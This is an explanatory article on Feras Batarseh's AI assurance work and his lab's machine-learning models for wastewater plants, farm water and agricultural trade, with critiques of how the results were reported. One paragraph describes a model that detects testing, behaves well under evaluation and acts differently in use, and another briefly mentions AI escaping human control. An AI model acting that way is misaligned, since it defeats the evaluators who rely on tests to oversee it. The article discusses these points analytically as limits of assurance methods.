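In the 2021 survey, Batarseh's main advice is to treat assurance as part of engineering rather than an afterthought. He and his co-authors want teams to set aside time and money for testing, check their data as well as their results, and involve users throughout. They think users should help decide how a system explains itself, since people differ on what makes a good explanation. They also want lawyers, physicians, economists and others to take part, because engineers alone can't settle whether an outcome is ethical.

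They favour automating assurance, including using AI to test AI, because they think it can reduce human error. But they concede that it is hard to tell whether an assurance method is valid. Automation does not solve that problem, because a faulty test produces wrong results whether a person or a program runs it, and a program can repeat the mistake across many systems before anyone notices.

In the CCI's article on her joint work with Batarseh, Freeman says that AI will be limited to things like Netflix suggestions and chess until people can assure it well enough to trust it. But the 2021 survey describes AI as already driving cars, guiding battlefield robots and recommending policies to officials, so people evidently put it to serious uses without waiting for the assurance she has in mind.

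Batarseh and colleagues write that safety matters more in defence than in education or energy. They also ask when engineers should "claim victory on AI safety" and when humans should be allowed to intervene, but leave both questions to future research.

They say almost nothing about the risk that very capable AI systems could escape human control. The survey includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, and a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The survey gives each a score of 3 but does not discuss their arguments. The 2022 scoring paper's abstract mentions "value loading", the problem of giving an AI system the values people want it to have, but only in a list of difficulties.

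In Batarseh's work, the adversary is usually an outsider who tampers with a model's inputs or data. Batarseh's methods are not designed for a model that detects when it is being tested, behaves well for that reason, and then behaves differently in use. Checking more of its outputs under the same conditions would not necessarily expose it.

His more recent public statements mostly concern particular applications. On Virginia Tech's *Curious Conversations* podcast (2024), for example, he talked about using AI to predict problems such as cloudy water and about the need to protect water systems from cyberattacks. RSU's 2026 biography of him lists trustworthy AI first among his research fields, followed by water systems, cyberbiosecurity and public policy.

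## The A3 Lab: models for agricultural trade and water systems

Batarseh runs Virginia Tech's AI Assurance and Applications (A3) Lab from Arlington, Virginia. Its members build machine-learning models for water systems and farms, and they study what makes such models hard to trust. The "show-stopper problems" the lab works on include explainability, security, causality and biased or incomplete data.

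In November 2025 the lab's *A3 Team* page listed Batarseh and about a dozen others, most of them graduate students. The page was out of date, since it still listed Md Nazmul Kabir Sikder as a doctoral student nine months after Virginia Tech published his dissertation. Outside collaborators include the economist Munisamy Gopinath of the University of Georgia. Batarseh, Freeman and several students also wrote *Trustworthy AI Solutions for Cyberbiosecurity Challenges in Water Supply Systems* (Mao, Yardimci et al., 2022) with two people from the consulting firm Deloitte. The lab's partners include two wastewater utilities, DC Water in Washington and AlexRenew in nearby Alexandria.

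### Farms and chip factories

The lab's newest study, which Virginia Tech announced in July 2026, is about competition for water between farms and semiconductor factories. Doctoral student Lauren Pincus, research associate Dan Sobien and Batarseh analysed factories, irrigation and water stress in all 50 states. According to Cardinal News' *Tech Briefs* (2026), they compared the factories' locations with drought risk and falling groundwater, among other measures.

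They call the result a causal model. It can estimate how a new factory in Arizona might affect irrigation in neighbouring states, according to *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026), Where the Food Comes From's reprint of the university's news release.

The factories' effect on water supplies is hard to isolate because, as Batarseh points out, most of them are in very dry states. A model based only on correlations would link factories with water shortages even if the factories used no water. One way to isolate a factory's effect is to compare how a river basin changes after the factory opens with how a similar basin without a factory changes over the same period. The news release has no figures on how well the model's estimates match what happened around real factories, so it gives readers little basis for judging the causal claims.

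Batarseh also says that making irrigation 10% or 20% more efficient would free water for chip-making. It would do so only if the wasted water had been evaporating or draining somewhere out of reach. Suppose farms take 100 units from a river, their crops use 70 and the other 30 drain back. If better equipment cuts the intake to 90 but the crops still use 70, only 20 drain back, and the river downstream is no fuller than before.

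### Forecasting agricultural trade

Batarseh's work with Gopinath began at George Mason. In November 2019 they and two colleagues presented *Application of Machine Learning in Forecasting International Trade Trends* at a symposium on AI in government. The *Research* page of Virginia Tech's A3 Lab also lists a Federal Reserve discussion paper on trade patterns (August 2020) and an article in the journal *Data & Policy* on forecasting agricultural trade (January 2021).

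In another paper, from April 2020, they applied machine learning to gravity models, a standard tool for explaining trade. In its simplest form, a gravity model is:

trade = constant × (size of economy A × size of economy B) / distance

Predicted trade doubles if one economy doubles in size, and halves if the distance between the countries doubles. An economist chooses this relationship in advance. A machine-learning model can find a more complicated relationship among many more variables, but that relationship may be harder to explain and may reflect chance patterns in past data.

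In *Public Policymaking for International Agricultural Trade using Association Rules* (2021), Batarseh, Gopinath and two colleagues studied trade using association rules, a technique Batarseh had used in his federal work to link software errors. One such rule might be "when country A buys less beef from B, it buys more from C". They also used ensemble models, which combine the predictions of several models.

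A trade war or a pandemic can make any of these forecasts badly wrong. Suppose a country sold $10 billion of soybeans to one buyer this year, and those sales have been growing by 5% a year. A model trained on past sales would forecast $10.5 billion for next year. If the buyer then imposes a tariff and purchases only $3 billion, the forecast is three and a half times actual sales. More years of the same data would not have helped, because they contain no sign of the buyer's decision. The next forecast may be wrong too, since the model's training data now includes a year that may never be repeated.

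Batarseh and his colleagues call such shocks "outlier events" and wrote several papers about them. *DeepAg* (2021) is about their effects on farm production. In another paper, from 2023, Gopinath, Batarseh and a colleague used a Bayesian classifier to identify anomalies in agricultural trade. Recognizing an abnormal year is easier than predicting one, but officials can still take it as a warning not to rely on the usual forecast.

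### Protecting and running a wastewater plant

In 2022 Batarseh's team worked with DC Water on its Blue Plains plant. In heavy rain, sewage and stormwater fill a long tunnel that serves as the plant's reservoir. If the tunnel overflows, untreated water pollutes the river. Operators can make room by pumping water out early, but then they have to treat it with chemicals, which costs more than the usual treatment with bacteria. They need three to five hours' notice to decide efficiently whether to pump early.

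*Realtime Management of Wastewater Treatment Plants Using AI* (Batarseh, Yardimci and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that looks for attacks and faults, forecasts the tunnel's water level and recommends when to run the pumps. The tool was one of three finalists in that year's Intelligent Water Systems Challenge, according to Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth Cyber Initiative partners with DC Water* (2022).

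The detector analyzes sequences of readings. A level of 20 feet may be normal, but a drop from 60 feet to 20 between two readings suggests that something is wrong with the data, because reservoirs drain gradually. The team used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes readings in order and keeps information about earlier ones.

DC Water lacked records of past attacks, so the team trained the detector on public data from a small laboratory system with two tanks. The data cover normal operation and 14 kinds of problems, including blocked sensors, leaking pipes and network attacks. The LSTM did better than the other methods the team tried.

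| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detecting an attack or fault | 90.2% |
| Telling deliberate from accidental trouble | 74% |
| Identifying which of the 15 situations it is | 70% |

In their summary, Batarseh and colleagues describe the first figure as "90% protection against cyberattacks". This is misleading because the figure comes from the laboratory tanks, and the dataset labels only two of the 15 situations as cyberattacks. They had also copied some of the data to give the situations more equal amounts of data. If all 15 were equally common in the test, a detector that always raised the alarm would be right 14 times out of 15, or 93% of the time.

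False alarms are also a concern. If the detector checked one reading a minute and wrongly flagged 9.8% of normal readings, operators would get about 141 false alarms a day.

The 74% is also hard to interpret because the dataset lists six of the situations as either deliberate or accidental. An object covering a sensor affects the readings the same way whether it fell there or somebody put it there, so a detector may be unable to tell which happened. The team acknowledges that the tanks were small and that the recordings were separate and of unequal length.

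For the forecasts, the team had real data from Blue Plains, with water levels for every half hour from August 2018 to March 2022. The model takes in 24 hours of data and forecasts the next four. To make it concentrate on high water, the team trained it to minimize the difference between cubes:

error = |actual level³ − forecast level³|

The levels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Forecasting 0.8 when the real level is 0.9 gives an error of 0.217, while forecasting 0.1 when it is 0.2 gives only 0.007. A forecast that is 0.1 too low therefore counts 31 times as much near the top of the range as near the bottom.

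The model predicted 34 peaks on the test data, where there were 39, and the team reports this as 87% accuracy. Their formula, as written, divides the number of predicted peaks by the number of actual ones, so it would give the same score to a model that predicted 34 peaks on the wrong days. They also say that the model kept forecasting too low for part of the test period and missed extreme levels. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the summary that the tool predicted every overflow from 2018 to 2022, although some of the missed peaks may not have been overflows.

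The team explained the forecasts with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The most important input was the water level itself, so it would have been useful to compare the model with the simplest forecast, that the level will stay the same for four hours. The team gives no figures for that comparison. SHAP's ranking can show operators which inputs the model relied on, but the team did not test whether it helped them make better decisions.

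The third part of the tool searches for a good pumping schedule. It starts with random schedules, simulates each one, discards any that would let the tunnel overflow, and repeatedly combines and alters the best remaining ones. In simulations of past storms, the resulting schedules cut the amount of chemically treated water from 99,400 million gallons to 76,531 million, a 23% reduction, though the summary gives 27%. Overflows fell from 3,200 million gallons to none.

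These results probably overstate how well the tool works, because the simulated storms span the same years as the forecasting model's data, 70% of which the team had used to train the model. A schedule's safety also depends on the accuracy of the forecast. If the forecast puts the peak 10 feet below the limit but is 15 feet too low, the water will rise 5 feet above the limit.

### A physical testbed

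Many other water systems also lack the attack records that DC Water lacks. Batarseh, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *ACWA* (2023) that most water systems face restrictions on sharing data, and that data on cyber incidents are especially scarce. They therefore built their own water system, the AI and Cyber for Water and Ag (ACWA) lab.

The lab opened in 2023 on the university's main campus in Blacksburg, and Virginia Tech (2023) called it the first in the world to combine cyberbiosecurity and AI automation for research on water security. According to a news release carried by EEJournal, it has pumps, tubing, and soil and biological systems, all linked to computer monitoring. Researchers can rearrange the layout to imitate different water networks.

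Researchers can cause a fault on a testbed without endangering anyone's drinking water. They also know exactly when the fault began, so they can label every reading correctly. A testbed's real equipment produces noise and delays that a computer simulation may leave out. But a testbed is much smaller than a city's network, so a detector trained on short pipes, where a change shows up in seconds, might do badly where the same change takes hours to arrive.

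The lab published several more detection studies after the DC Water project. In *P2O* (2023), Kulkarni, Yardimci, Sikder and Batarseh again tried to classify anomalies as deliberate or accidental. That year, Sikder, Batarseh and two others also published *DeepH2O*, which uses deep learning to detect attacks on water distribution systems. Other researchers cite it in *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026).

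In his dissertation, *AI Methods for Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sikder (2025) combined real data from wastewater plants with synthetic control-system readings and corrupted data from a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network produces fake records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Artificial data can make up for missing attack records, but a detector may learn patterns peculiar to the generated data rather than the signs of a real attack. Sikder notes that attackers often change the data as little as possible, which makes detection harder.

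### Better forecasts at two utilities

In June 2025 the lab published a more elaborate forecasting model, cP2O. In *Context-driven Deep Learning Forecasting for Wastewater Treatment Plants*, Sikder and Batarseh tested it on tunnel levels at Blue Plains and nitrate levels at AlexRenew. Nitrate forecasts could help a plant control its treatment and comply with water-quality standards.

The model first separates each series of readings into an underlying level and a repeating pattern. Suppose flow is usually 20% above average at a certain hour of the week, and the reading at that hour is 132. Dividing by 1.2 removes the pattern and gives 110. If the previous level was 100 and the model gives this adjusted reading half the weight, the updated level is 105. A neural network adjusts the weight as conditions change.

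Another network condenses outside information, such as rainfall, river flow and population, into a short list of numbers. The model adds these to the plant's own readings and passes everything to a modified LSTM, which updates its memory at each step like this:

new memory = u × new information + f × recent memory + (1 − u − f) × older memory

If u is 0.5 and f is 0.3, older memory gets the remaining 0.2. This helps the model follow a storm from hour to hour without losing slower patterns.

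cP2O gives a central forecast and a range that should contain the real value 90% of the time. Sikder and Batarseh use unequal penalties to set the top of the range. If the water rises 10 units above the top, the penalty is 9.5, but if it stays 10 units below, the penalty is only 0.5. Training with these penalties raises the top of the range until about 5% of readings lie above it.

Compared with strong existing models, cP2O cut the average percentage error by 22% for tunnel levels and 19% for nitrate. If another model's forecasts were off by 10% on average, a 22% cut would reduce that to 7.8%. The ranges contained 90.5% of the readings, with 5.9% below and 3.6% above, which is close to the target. These results on past data are good evidence of validity, one of the properties in Batarseh's definition of assurance. Sikder and Batarseh also mention greater "resilience", a hoped-for benefit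 of better forecasts that these error figures do not measure.

Percentage error is a poor guide to overflows, however, because it gives the least weight to errors when the tunnel is nearly full. If the water level is measured from the bottom of the tunnel, a 5-foot error is 50% when the water is 10 feet deep but less than 4% when it is 130 feet deep. Sikder and Batarseh also report a lower root mean squared error, which gives a 5-foot error the same weight at any depth.

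The ranges could likewise be accurate on average and still fail in storms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 readings came during storms. At the reported rate, 36 of the 1,000 would lie above the range. If all 36 came during storms, the range would have been too low for 72% of the storm readings.

The results at two plants suggest that the design can be useful in more than one place. But the researchers trained a separate version for each plant, so the results don't show that a model trained at one plant would work at another. No independent group appears to have published a trial of any of the lab's water models in a working utility.

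In Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought* (2026), Craig Ramseyer, a geographer at the university, says that AI models generally have higher error than physics-based weather models on the most extreme events, so forecasters use the two together. Batarseh is more enthusiastic in the same piece, saying that deep learning can combine satellite images, soil sensors and weather data to find early signs of drought that traditional statistical models miss.
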